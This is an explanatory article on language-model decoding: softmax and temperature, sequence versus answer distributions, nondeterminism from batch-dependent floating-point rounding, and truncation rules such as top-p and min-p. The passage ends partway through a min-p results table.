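# How language models sample their outputs, and whether the output distribution limits what they can express

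## From hidden state to sampled token

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in a fixed list comes next. A separate, much simpler procedure then chooses one entry from the list, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network. Researchers call this procedure decoding or, when it involves chance, sampling.

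One prompt can produce different replies because the network computes probabilities and a separate procedure then samples a token from them. The network does a great deal of computation to produce those probabilities, but the procedure keeps only one token, so it is not obvious how much of the computation the output reflects. It is also unclear whether a false sentence comes from the probabilities themselves or from an unlucky pick.

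### One step of generation

Suppose the prompt is "She drank a cup of". Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, but a rare one may be several. The model converts each token to a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier positions in the text to each vector, and another step then transforms each vector separately. The vector for one position at one layer is called a hidden state. The model predicts the next token from the final hidden state h, which is the last layer's vector at the last position. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the length of h at roughly a thousand to ten thousand numbers and the vocabulary at ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens.

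The output layer, which many papers call the LM head or the unembedding, is a matrix W with one row per token. Multiplying W by the final hidden state h gives the logits, z = Wh, with one score per token. For example, suppose h is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has four tokens, whose rows in W are (1, 0) for "tea", (0, 1) for "coffee", (1, −2) for "water" and (−1, 1) for "ink". The logits are then 2, 1, 0 and −1. The two numbers in h determine all four logits, so the model cannot set the four independently, and real models have a rank limit of the same kind.

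Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over all tokens u.

For the four tokens, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37. They sum to 11.48, so "tea" gets 7.39 / 11.48, or 0.64, and the others get 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. These four probabilities are the next-token distribution. Adding the same constant to every logit would leave them unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

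In exact arithmetic, the same prompt and model always give the same distribution, so randomness enters only when a token is drawn. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length 1. Each token covers a segment as long as its probability, so the boundaries between the four tokens are at 0.644, 0.881 and 0.968. A random number of 0.30 lands on "tea" and one of 0.70 lands on "coffee". The random number carries no information about language. Many programs use a faster method that gives the same probabilities, the Gumbel-max trick, which adds independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and picks the token with the largest total. With either method, "tea" is the most likely token, but another token is drawn about 36% of the time.

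The program then appends the chosen token to the input and runs the network again. Each pass depends on the tokens already drawn, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 passes through the network and 500 draws. The loop ends when the program draws a special end token or reaches a length limit.

Rewording the prompt changes h before any token is drawn, so it is a source of variation separate from sampling. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) used models to label business texts and found that minor choices, such as the prompt's wording or the model used, could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

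### Temperature and entropy

Users and developers can reshape the distribution before the draw. The commonest way is the temperature T, a number that divides every logit before the softmax, so that exp(z(v)) becomes exp(z(v)/T). For the toy model this gives:

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2 | 0.865 | 0.644 | 0.455 |
| coffee | 1 | 0.117 | 0.237 | 0.276 |
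| water | 0 | 0.016 | 0.087 | 0.167 |
| ink | −1 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.102 |
| Entropy in bits | | 0.66 | 1.37 | 1.80 |

Temperature changes how much more probable one token is than another, but not their ranking. At temperature 1, a gap of one between two logits makes the token with the higher logit 2.72 times as probable as the other. At 0.5, the same gap makes it 7.39 times as probable, and at 2, only 1.65 times.

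The bottom row gives the entropy, H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), which measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token is certain, and for four tokens its maximum is 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. Raising the temperature raises the entropy.

Lowering the temperature towards zero pushes the top token's probability towards 1. At T = 0.1, "tea" is about 22,000 times as probable as "coffee". The limit is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Dividing by zero is undefined, so software that accepts a temperature of 0 skips the draw and picks the token with the largest logit.

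Temperature scaling leaves even the least likely token some chance of being sampled. Most deployed systems therefore add truncation, which removes unlikely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest before sampling.

According to Aboulalaâ, the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set temperature to 1.0 by default, while DeepSeek reports using 0.6 in its web chat. The setting is disappearing from some of the strongest models. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance on hard mathematics and reasoning. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message rejecting a temperature of 0.2 and allowing only the default of 1. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, says Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and the two common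 truncation settings. Researchers who want to vary temperature increasingly need a model with public weights, so their findings may not carry over to the products most people use.

### Three distributions over the same output

A whole text has a probability too. By the chain rule it is the product of the next-token probabilities, each one computed with the earlier tokens in place:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

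Sampling token by token at temperature 1, without truncation, produces each text with exactly this probability. The product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. All heads is the most likely sequence of 100 tosses, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts. By the same arithmetic, a model that gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at every step will almost never produce its most probable 100-token text when it samples, so we should expect different runs to produce different texts.

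The sequence distribution assigns a probability to each whole text. Most users care instead about the answer, which can be worded in many ways. Suppose someone asks a toy model for the capital of Australia. Its first token is "It's" with probability 0.40, "Sydney" with 0.35 or "Canberra" with 0.25. If the first token is "It's", the next is "Canberra" with probability 0.75 or "Sydney" with 0.25. Every text ends after the city's name.

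| Text | Calculation | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.35 | 0.35 | Sydney |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.40 × 0.75 | 0.30 | Canberra |
| "Canberra" | 0.25 | 0.25 | Canberra |
| "It's Sydney" | 0.40 × 0.25 | 0.10 | Sydney |

The most probable first token is "It's". The most probable text is "Sydney", which is wrong. The answer Canberra has two wordings, with a combined probability of 0.55, against 0.45 for the answer Sydney. Greedy decoding would return "It's Canberra", which names the right city but is only the second most probable text. So "the model's most likely output" can mean the most probable first token, the most probable text or the most probable answer, and these can differ.

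Strings such as "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when they mean the same thing, a problem that Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named in *Surface Form Competition*. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, handle it with a function that maps every text to a class of equivalent answers. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its texts, and these sums form the answer distribution. In practice, a second language model does the mapping by extracting a short standard answer from each text, so its mistakes affect the measurement.

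Models that write out their reasoning before they answer have even more ways to reach the same answer. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, write the probability of an answer a to a prompt x as m(a | x) = Σ π(z | x) π(a | x, z). The sum runs over every reasoning trace z that the model might produce (z here stands for a text, not a logit). Each term is the probability of a trace multiplied by the probability of the answer given that trace. An answer can therefore be the most probable one even if every individual text containing it is improbable.

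Nobody can compute such a sum exactly for a real model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens. Researchers instead estimate the answer distribution by running the prompt many times and counting the answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed doing this for reasoning problems by sampling varied reasoning paths and returning the most common answer. The estimate is rough when there are few runs. With 100 runs and a true probability of 0.55, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so Sydney could still come out ahead by chance.

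### What training does to the probabilities

The first phase of training, on a large body of text, produces a base model, whose probabilities approximate how often each token follows in such text. Post-training covers all later training, such as instruction tuning on example dialogues and reinforcement learning that rewards good replies. In the standard formula for learning from human feedback, which Aboulalaâ sets out, developers maximise the expected reward r minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each whole reply by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If one reply receives one unit more reward than another and β is 0.5, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of about 7.4. A chat model at temperature 1 therefore samples from a distribution that post-training has shifted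 towards replies with higher reward.

The tilt matters for anyone who wants to read a probability as a degree of confidence. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time, for example, on questions where it gives its leading answer a probability of 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration on the answer distribution for models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models that replied with a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, but post-trained models and base models that reasoned step by step first were not. Their explanation is still partly conjecture, because they have fully proved only one of its three steps, but the measured difference does not depend on it.

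Even if a model's token probabilities were perfectly calibrated, they would measure how likely the text is, not whether it is true. Aboulalaâ points out that no term in the text-prediction objective refers to the world, so a false sentence that resembles the training text can have a high probability. Fluent statements that are false or unsupported are called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that both training and the usual tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, which would leave false statements in the distribution before decoding begins.

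### How one draw changes the rest

Because every token becomes part of the next input, one sampled token can make two runs produce different texts. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Billy woke up in a", where continuing with "hotel" or "spaceship" leads to very different stories. In a real case from the paper, OpenAI's now dated GPT-3.5 was answering a physics question. It had written an equation that works out to the correct 8.9 m/s² and was starting to state the result. The next digit was "9" with probability 0.54 and "8" with probability 0.29, and the model wrote 9.8. Greedy decoding would always choose the wrong digit here, while sampling would sometimes choose the right one.

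To find such points systematically, Bigelow and colleagues went through one reply per question, token by token. Wherever another token had a probability of at least 5%, they substituted it, let the model finish the text 30 times, and recorded how the final answers shifted. They did this for about 30 questions in each of seven tasks. The share of questions with at least one abrupt shift along the original reply ranged from 0% on a simple coin-flip puzzle to 63% on a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, and was 27% on school mathematics problems. The results show that forks occur, sometimes in odd places. In one mathematics problem, the final answer depended on an opening bracket. But the study tested one old model on few questions per task, so it can't establish how common forks are in current systems.

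In another case, the model had to identify an American actress born on a certain day in 1972. Up to the 34th token, its most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Then it wrote "Mia", the first name of an actress born on the same day in 1967, and after that nearly all continuations ended in the wrong answer. The confidence estimated from the first token of that reply was about 40%, while the estimate from the last token was almost 100%.

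Models often do not recover from such a start. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) designed questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to state a wrong answer and then defend it with further false claims. When asked separately, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%. The models were able to reject these claims, but the text they had already written made them less likely to do so.

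*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives a more recent example. It weakened an internal direction that raises the scores of frequent tokens in a small Llama model. In three school mathematics problems, greedy decoding from the original and altered models produced the same text up to a single token, where the original chose a common token. In one problem, the original wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left out the birthday host, while the altered model wrote "invited" and got the sum right. The better tokens had already ranked second or third in the original model, so its distribution reflected the relevant knowledge, but greedy decoding did not select them. The paper presents the three problems as illustrations and makes no claim about how often this happens.

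### Where something could be lost

Information can disappear at three points between the network's computation and the answer that a reader takes away.

The step from a model's hidden state, h, to its next-token distribution may limit what the model can express. The hidden state may hold information that never affects the logits, or the output layer may be unable to express a distribution that the task calls for. The distribution has many more entries than h, but they all depend on h, so comparing the number of entries in each does not settle whether either problem occurs.

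The draw also loses information because it replaces the whole distribution with one token. If the program draws "tea", the token doesn't show that "coffee" had a probability of 24%. The architecture reduces this loss. In the equations that Aboulalaâ gives, attention at later positions reads the hidden states of earlier positions, layer by layer, so later positions can still use much of the computation behind a rejected token. The exception is the final hidden state, which only the output layer reads.

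If someone asks the toy model the Australian question once at temperature 1, it will answer "Sydney" 45% of the time, and nothing in the reply will show that Canberra had more support. Repeated runs reveal that support, but they take more computation and require a rule for which texts count as the same answer. That rule is easy to write for city names. It is harder for computer programs, because two programs can implement the same method with different variable names and structure, and a simple count of matching texts would treat them as different answers.

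## One prompt run a thousand times at temperature zero

Greedy decoding makes no random draw, so in exact arithmetic it would return the same text every time. But computers round their results, which can change the text. In September 2025, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab reported a test of this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model with public weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

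All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so this first split introduced no error. It produced only two groups of replies, so later splits must account for the rest of the 80 different texts. In a repeat of the test with modified versions of the routines that do the model's arithmetic, all 1,000 replies were identical.

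### How other people's requests change the arithmetic

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Language models often run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. The next number it can hold above 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give a sum that comes out differently in BF16 depending on which numbers the computer adds first:

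(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027: the bracket rounds to 1, and 1.0027 then rounds to 1 again

In the first order, the two small numbers add up to just enough to round the result up. In the second, each is rounded away separately. The 32-bit format (FP32) gives the same result for this sum in both orders because the values it can represent are much closer together.

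A language model does an enormous number of such sums. Multiplying the output layer by the final hidden state requires adding thousands of products for every token in the vocabulary, and the earlier layers do similar work. A program called a kernel carries out each operation on a graphics processor (GPU), which has many cores working at once. A server processes several users' requests together, as a batch, to use the chip efficiently.

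The batch size affects how the kernel divides the work. If the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums. If it is small, there are too few sums to keep every core busy, so a fast kernel splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and adds up the partial results. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding.

The batch size in turn depends on how many other people are using the server. A user who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get slightly different logits, even though nothing from other users' prompts has leaked into theirs. He points out that the server is deterministic in the sense that exactly the same set of requests would produce the same outputs. But no user can see or control the whole set.

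### From a rounding error to a different word

Most of these differences don't change the output, because the same token remains the most probable. They can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, the first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token however small its lead, so the two runs wrote different words and continued from different texts.

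Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured how often this happens by comparing batched runs of five open models with a fixed reference run. They counted only steps at which the two texts still agreed. The token changed at 0.3% to 1.3% of those steps, which sounds negligible. But if each step had an independent 0.5% chance of a flip, a reply of 200 tokens would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. (Real flips cluster at particular points, as the Feynman replies show, so this is only a rough guide.)

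Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same texts through a small Qwen model, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and at all 62 the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. Only 4.3% of all steps had a gap that small. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing.

It is less clear whether errors build up as the reply gets longer. *LLM-42* (2026) describes small numerical drifts that spread from one decoding step to the next until they change a token. Chu and colleagues looked for such a drift in the values that attention stores for earlier tokens, but the deviation stayed flat until the first flip and then jumped, about 41-fold for one set of values in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that an ordinary rounding error causes a flip when two tokens are nearly tied, without any build-up.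 Near-ties don't explain every flip, though. In one of the five models they tested, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, about a tenth of the flips involved a token that ranked outside the top 50 in the other run.

### The usual explanation, and why He rejects it

Before this work, people commonly blamed parallel execution. A GPU runs thousands of calculations at the same time, and they finish in an unpredictable order. If the chip adds each partial result to a running total as soon as it arrives (an operation called an atomic add), the order of addition can change from run to run, even for identical input. He quotes a passage from Yuan and colleagues as an example of this view.

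Horace He accepts that atomic adds would make results vary between runs, but argues that the computation that produces a model's logits usually contains none. Software libraries have mostly adopted methods that combine partial results in a fixed order, with little loss of speed. To check, he multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and every result was identical to the last bit. The GPU was just as parallel in this test as in ordinary use, so parallelism alone can't explain the 80 different texts.

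Later tests on whole models mostly support him. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that repeated runs gave identical results when the hardware, software, number format and division of work between GPUs were held fixed, apart from a few kernels that still used atomic operations. But timing can matter in some programs. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) found in *The Silent Hyperparameter* that LMDeploy, a program for running trained models, broke exact ties between logits according to which parallel thread got there first. Correcting this changed one model's score on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, by seven questions, or 3.54 percentage points.

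### Kernels that always add in the same order

He's remedy was to make the kernels batch-invariant, so that they add up the numbers for a request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. This meant changing three operations: matrix multiplication, attention and a normalisation step that rescales the hidden states. For matrix multiplication, he divided the work the same way for every batch size, which ran about 20% slower than the standard library. For attention, he fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number, so a text with 1,000 stored positions, for example, always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The modified kernels still round. They give the same answer to the Feynman prompt each time, but nothing makes that answer better than the other 79.

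In a speed test, a smaller Qwen model wrote 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Developers of the main open programs soon built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the two faster versions of the SGLang program's deterministic mode. Over 50 trials per test, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. vLLM, another widely used program, has a similar mode, which its *Batch Invariance* still labels as beta.

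The slowdown can be much greater for larger models spread over several GPUs. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. They attribute much of this to the deterministic modes using one conservative kernel for each operation. These modes do so because the software otherwise chooses kernels according to the batch, which is a second way the batch can affect the output. Their own system keeps faster kernels and fixes only the choices that depend on the batch, which reduced the ratio to between 1.04 and 1.17. They measured this themselves, and the result depends on tuning the system for the expected traffic.

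Running everything in FP32 also makes text nearly repeatable, but Yuan and colleagues report that it takes twice the memory and time. Chu and colleagues keep the fast kernels and recompute a token only when the top two logits are close, which happened at 18.56% of steps for Llama 3.1 8B. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained small models to leave wider gaps between the top two logits. This cut flips by 35%, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points, and the method doesn't guarantee repeatable text.

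Even with batch invariance, rerunning a test on other hardware can still produce different text. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that splitting a model across a different number of GPUs also changes the order of addition.

### How much the scores move

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. A reasoning model with seven billion parameters varied the most. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. That competition has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.33 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point, although over 90% of its answers differed in wording. So numerical differences change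 the text of answers far more often than their scores, and a large enough test averages out much of the effect. All four models were small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on SGLang, its answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

Changes in settings can matter more than rounding. Pape and colleagues ran five open models on six programs with the same weights and hardware, a temperature of 0 and one request at a time. The largest gap between programs was 16.6 points, for a DeepSeek reasoning model on the school mathematics problems. Most of it arose because Ollama, the program with the lowest score, by default penalised tokens that had already appeared, and also added an extra start token to the prompt. Removing the penalty raised the score by 11.67 points, and removing the start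 token raised it by 7.35. Once the settings matched, speed optimisations still moved some scores by a few points, but in no consistent direction.

Many chat systems put the current date in hidden instructions before a user's prompt, and this date can affect the output. In *Dating the Model* (2026), changing only the date affected Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test more than changing the batch size, number format or GPU type did.

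### When the trainer and the sampler disagree

Rounding can cause more trouble in reinforcement learning. One program samples replies from the model, and another recomputes the probability of each token in order to adjust the weights. The two programs use different kernels, so their probabilities differ slightly. Xin and colleagues found that the two probabilities matched to the last bit for only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens. Training therefore uses replies from a slightly different distribution than the one being adjusted.

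He compared three training runs on mathematics problems. With no correction, the reward collapsed partway through. A run that reweighted the samples to correct for the difference between the sampler and the trainer stayed stable, and so did a run in which the two matched exactly. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that, in a test on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, exact matching led to a higher reward in fewer steps, but the run was 2.4 times slower.

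These single demonstrations don't establish how often a mismatch ruins training. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) supports the causal claim across a wide range of set-ups, but also finds that well-chosen corrections come close to the results of exact matching. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes a simpler remedy, which is to switch from BF16 to FP16, another 16-bit format. FP16 has three more bits of precision, which makes the rounding steps eight times finer, and in the paper's experiments the switch removed nearly all of the mismatch.

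### What a random seed fixes

Two replies to the same prompt can differ for three separate reasons, and each needs its own remedy.

| Source of variation | Present at temperature 0? | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The deliberate random draw | No | Greedy decoding, or a fixed seed with unchanged probabilities |
| Numerical differences | Yes | Batch-invariant kernels on a fixed set-up |
| A silent change of model or settings | Yes | Fixed, recorded versions and settings |

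A random seed is the starting value for a formula that generates random-looking numbers. Reusing a seed guarantees only the same sequence of numbers. Sampling at temperature 0 doesn't use random numbers, so the seed has no effect.

Above temperature 0, the token depends on both the random number and the probabilities. In the toy model of the tea drinker, "tea" covers the line from 0 to 0.6439, so a seed that produces 0.6438 gives "tea". If a rounding difference moved the boundary to 0.6437, the same random number would give "coffee". Rounding can therefore change the token even at a fixed seed, as it can in greedy decoding, but it does so when the random number falls close to a boundary rather than when two tokens nearly tie for first place.

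Changing the batch can also change the random draw. LMSYS found this problem in the standard sampling function of PyTorch, the library SGLang is built on. SGLang's deterministic mode instead uses the Gumbel-max trick, with noise computed directly from each request's seed. Combined with batch-invariant kernels, this makes replies repeatable even at temperatures above 0.

Users of a commercial service usually can't arrange any of this. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that outputs from thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's service still diverged at a small number of token positions. The provider may also replace the model or the software behind the same name, and a seed neither prevents nor reveals the change. Pape and colleagues therefore ask providers to send each reply with a system fingerprint, a code that changes whenever the underlying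 system does.

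## Repetitive text and the rules that discard unlikely tokens

Greedy decoding's text can still be poor even when it is repeatable. The classic evidence is *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019). For each decoding method it tested, GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, wrote 5,000 continuations of web page openings, each up to 200 tokens long. Methods that aimed for the most probable text produced repetition, while sampling from the full distribution produced text that drifted into nonsense.

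One of the methods, beam search, looks for a probable text rather than a probable next token. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each with every possible token, and keeps the most probable results. When continuing a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search named a Mexican university and then repeated the name until the text ended. Sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent text instead, in which a professor told Sky News about cattle that say "Lunch, marge."

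| Source of text | Perplexity | Texts that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Full sampling, temperature 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Full sampling, temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens in a text. This mean was about 8% for text written by people, 67% for greedy decoding, and 4% for sampling from the full distribution at temperature 1. A text counted as a loop if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

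The human text was far less probable than the loops, so a better search for probable text would not have found anything like it. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, which makes ordinary writing less predictable than it could be. They also found that, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, each repetition made the next one more probable. Greedy decoding can't escape such a loop, because it never picks the less probable token that would end it.

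Full sampling revealed a different fault in the model, which drew improbable tokens more often than people use them. If the model's probabilities matched human writing exactly, its samples would have the same perplexity as human writing on average, but they had nearly twice as much.

### The most probable translation is often empty

In translation, the source sentence limits what the output can be, which might make maximising probability safer. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) tested this in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* by finding the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. An exact search is possible because adding a token always lowers a text's probability, so the program can abandon a partial translation once it is less probable than the best complete one found so far.

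For 51.8% of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty, containing only the end token. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation that runs from 0 to 100. Greedy decoding scored 29.3, and beam search with ten partial translations scored 30.3. Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of sentences, and in many cases this improved its output. Wider beams missed the most probable translation slightly less often but gave worse translations, because the output became too short. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, also shows quality peaking at a beam size of ten.

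The most probable text can be very unlike the texts that a model usually produces. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.7. The translation's probability is then 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If the model gives the end token a probability of 0.001 at the start, an empty translation is more probable than the good one. Yet sampling would return an empty translation only about once in 1,000 attempts. The other 999 would be longer translations, drawn from a huge number of possibilities that each have a tiny probability.

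By the same arithmetic, the problem should be worse for longer sentences, and it was: the most probable translation was empty for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. Excluding very short outputs didn't solve the problem, because the search then tended to return translations less than half as long as the source. But when Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search beat beam search by 0.9 BLEU points on the part of the test they could run. This suggests that probability is a reasonable guide only when comparing translations of equal length. With a stronger model, the empty translation was the most probable for 25.8% of sentences, so the rate depends on the model, and we can't infer the rate for a modern chat model from these small translation systems.

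### How a small chance of a bad token adds up

Sampling avoids the single most probable text, but it can pick tokens from the tail of the distribution, which consists of thousands of tokens that each have a very low probability. Aboulalaâ connects the tail to the training loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss penalises a model heavily for giving a real continuation almost no probability, but only lightly for giving some probability to a bad one.

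If a model moves 1% of its probability to nonsense tokens at every step, its loss rises by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 per token. If it instead gives a probability of one in a million to a token that really follows 1% of the time, its loss rises by about 0.08, eight times as much. So a model can have a very good training loss and still put some probability on nonsense.

If each sampled token has a 1% chance of being bad, a 200-token text has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of containing no bad tokens. If the chance per token is only 0.1%, a 200-token text avoids them all 82% of the time, but a 2,000-token text does so only 14% of the time. These figures assume that the draws are independent. In practice, one bad token can lead to more, because the model must then continue a text unlike those it was trained on.

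Truncation discards the least likely tokens before sampling, using low probability as a sign of a bad token because it cannot identify bad tokens directly. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a true probability above zero. For example, if the model never overstates a probability by more than 0.001, any token it assigns more than 0.001 must have a true probability above zero. One known source of such errors is the softmax bottleneck, a limit on which distributions the output layer can produce. The guarantee is weak because a possible token can still be a poor choice. The threshold also removes good but rare tokens.

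### Where each rule cuts

Three truncation rules are in common use:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability.

Each rule then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so they add up to 1 again. Two example distributions over seven tokens show how the rules differ. The peaked one is 0.85, 0.07, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The flat one is 0.20, 0.18, 0.16, 0.14, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.09.

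| Rule | Kept from the peaked distribution | Kept from the flat distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 3 | 3 tokens, total 0.95 | 3 tokens, total 0.54 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 2 tokens, total 0.92 | 6 tokens, total 0.91 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 1 token, total 0.85 | 7 tokens, total 1.00 |

Top-k keeps three tokens from both the peaked and the flat distribution, although the flat distribution's fourth token is nearly as likely as its third. Top-p keeps more tokens when the distribution is flat. The number kept changes even more with min-p. Its cut-off is 0.085 for the peaked distribution, so it keeps only the top token, and 0.02 for the flat one, so it keeps every token.

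Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p and found that a setting of 0.95 gave a perplexity of 13.13, close to the 12.38 of human text, and produced loops in 0.36% of texts. Top-k gave a perplexity of 6.88 with k = 40 and 13.82 with k = 640. They also combined human ratings with the model's probabilities into a score that rises as generated text becomes harder to tell from human text. Top-p scored 0.97, top-k with k = 640 scored 0.94, and full sampling scored 0.67. For the truncated methods, they mixed 10% of the full distribution back in, because the score would otherwise have been close to zero. So truncation clearly helped this model, but the advantage of top-p over a well-chosen k was small.

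Other rules use entropy. Locally typical sampling compares each token's information content, −log₂ p, with the entropy of the distribution. It adds tokens in order, starting with the closest match, until their probabilities reach a chosen total. For the flat distribution above, the entropy is 2.76 bits and the top token carries 2.32 bits. With a total of 0.5, the rule keeps the second to fifth tokens and drops the most probable one. Eta sampling lowers its probability threshold when entropy is high, and Mirostat adjusts its cut-off during generation to keep the text near a target perplexity.

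Temperature complicates all of this, because the result depends on whether the program applies it before or after truncation. If it comes after, the temperature can't change which tokens survive. If it comes first, as in the widely used Transformers and vLLM programs, min-p keeps a token when

z(v) ≥ z(top) − T × ln(1/f),

where f is the chosen fraction. With f = 0.1, the rule keeps tokens within 2.3 logits of the top one at temperature 1 and within 6.9 at temperature 3. The set therefore grows with temperature, although often less than with top-p. In an example from Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, the paper that presented min-p to researchers, a prompt describes a rainbow as the result of the "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of" something. At temperature 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3%, but at temperature 3 it has only 34.4%. Top-p then still allows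 "a" and "moisture", while min-p allows only "light" and "sunlight".

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improved both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. Their paper received the 18th-highest review score at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Its main tests used Mistral 7B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems and difficult science questions. These are the percentages of mathematics problems it solved:

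| Temperature | Full sampling | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.56 | 36.09 | 35.18 |
| 1.0 | 17.51 | 27.67 | 30.86 |
| 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 18.42 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.21 |

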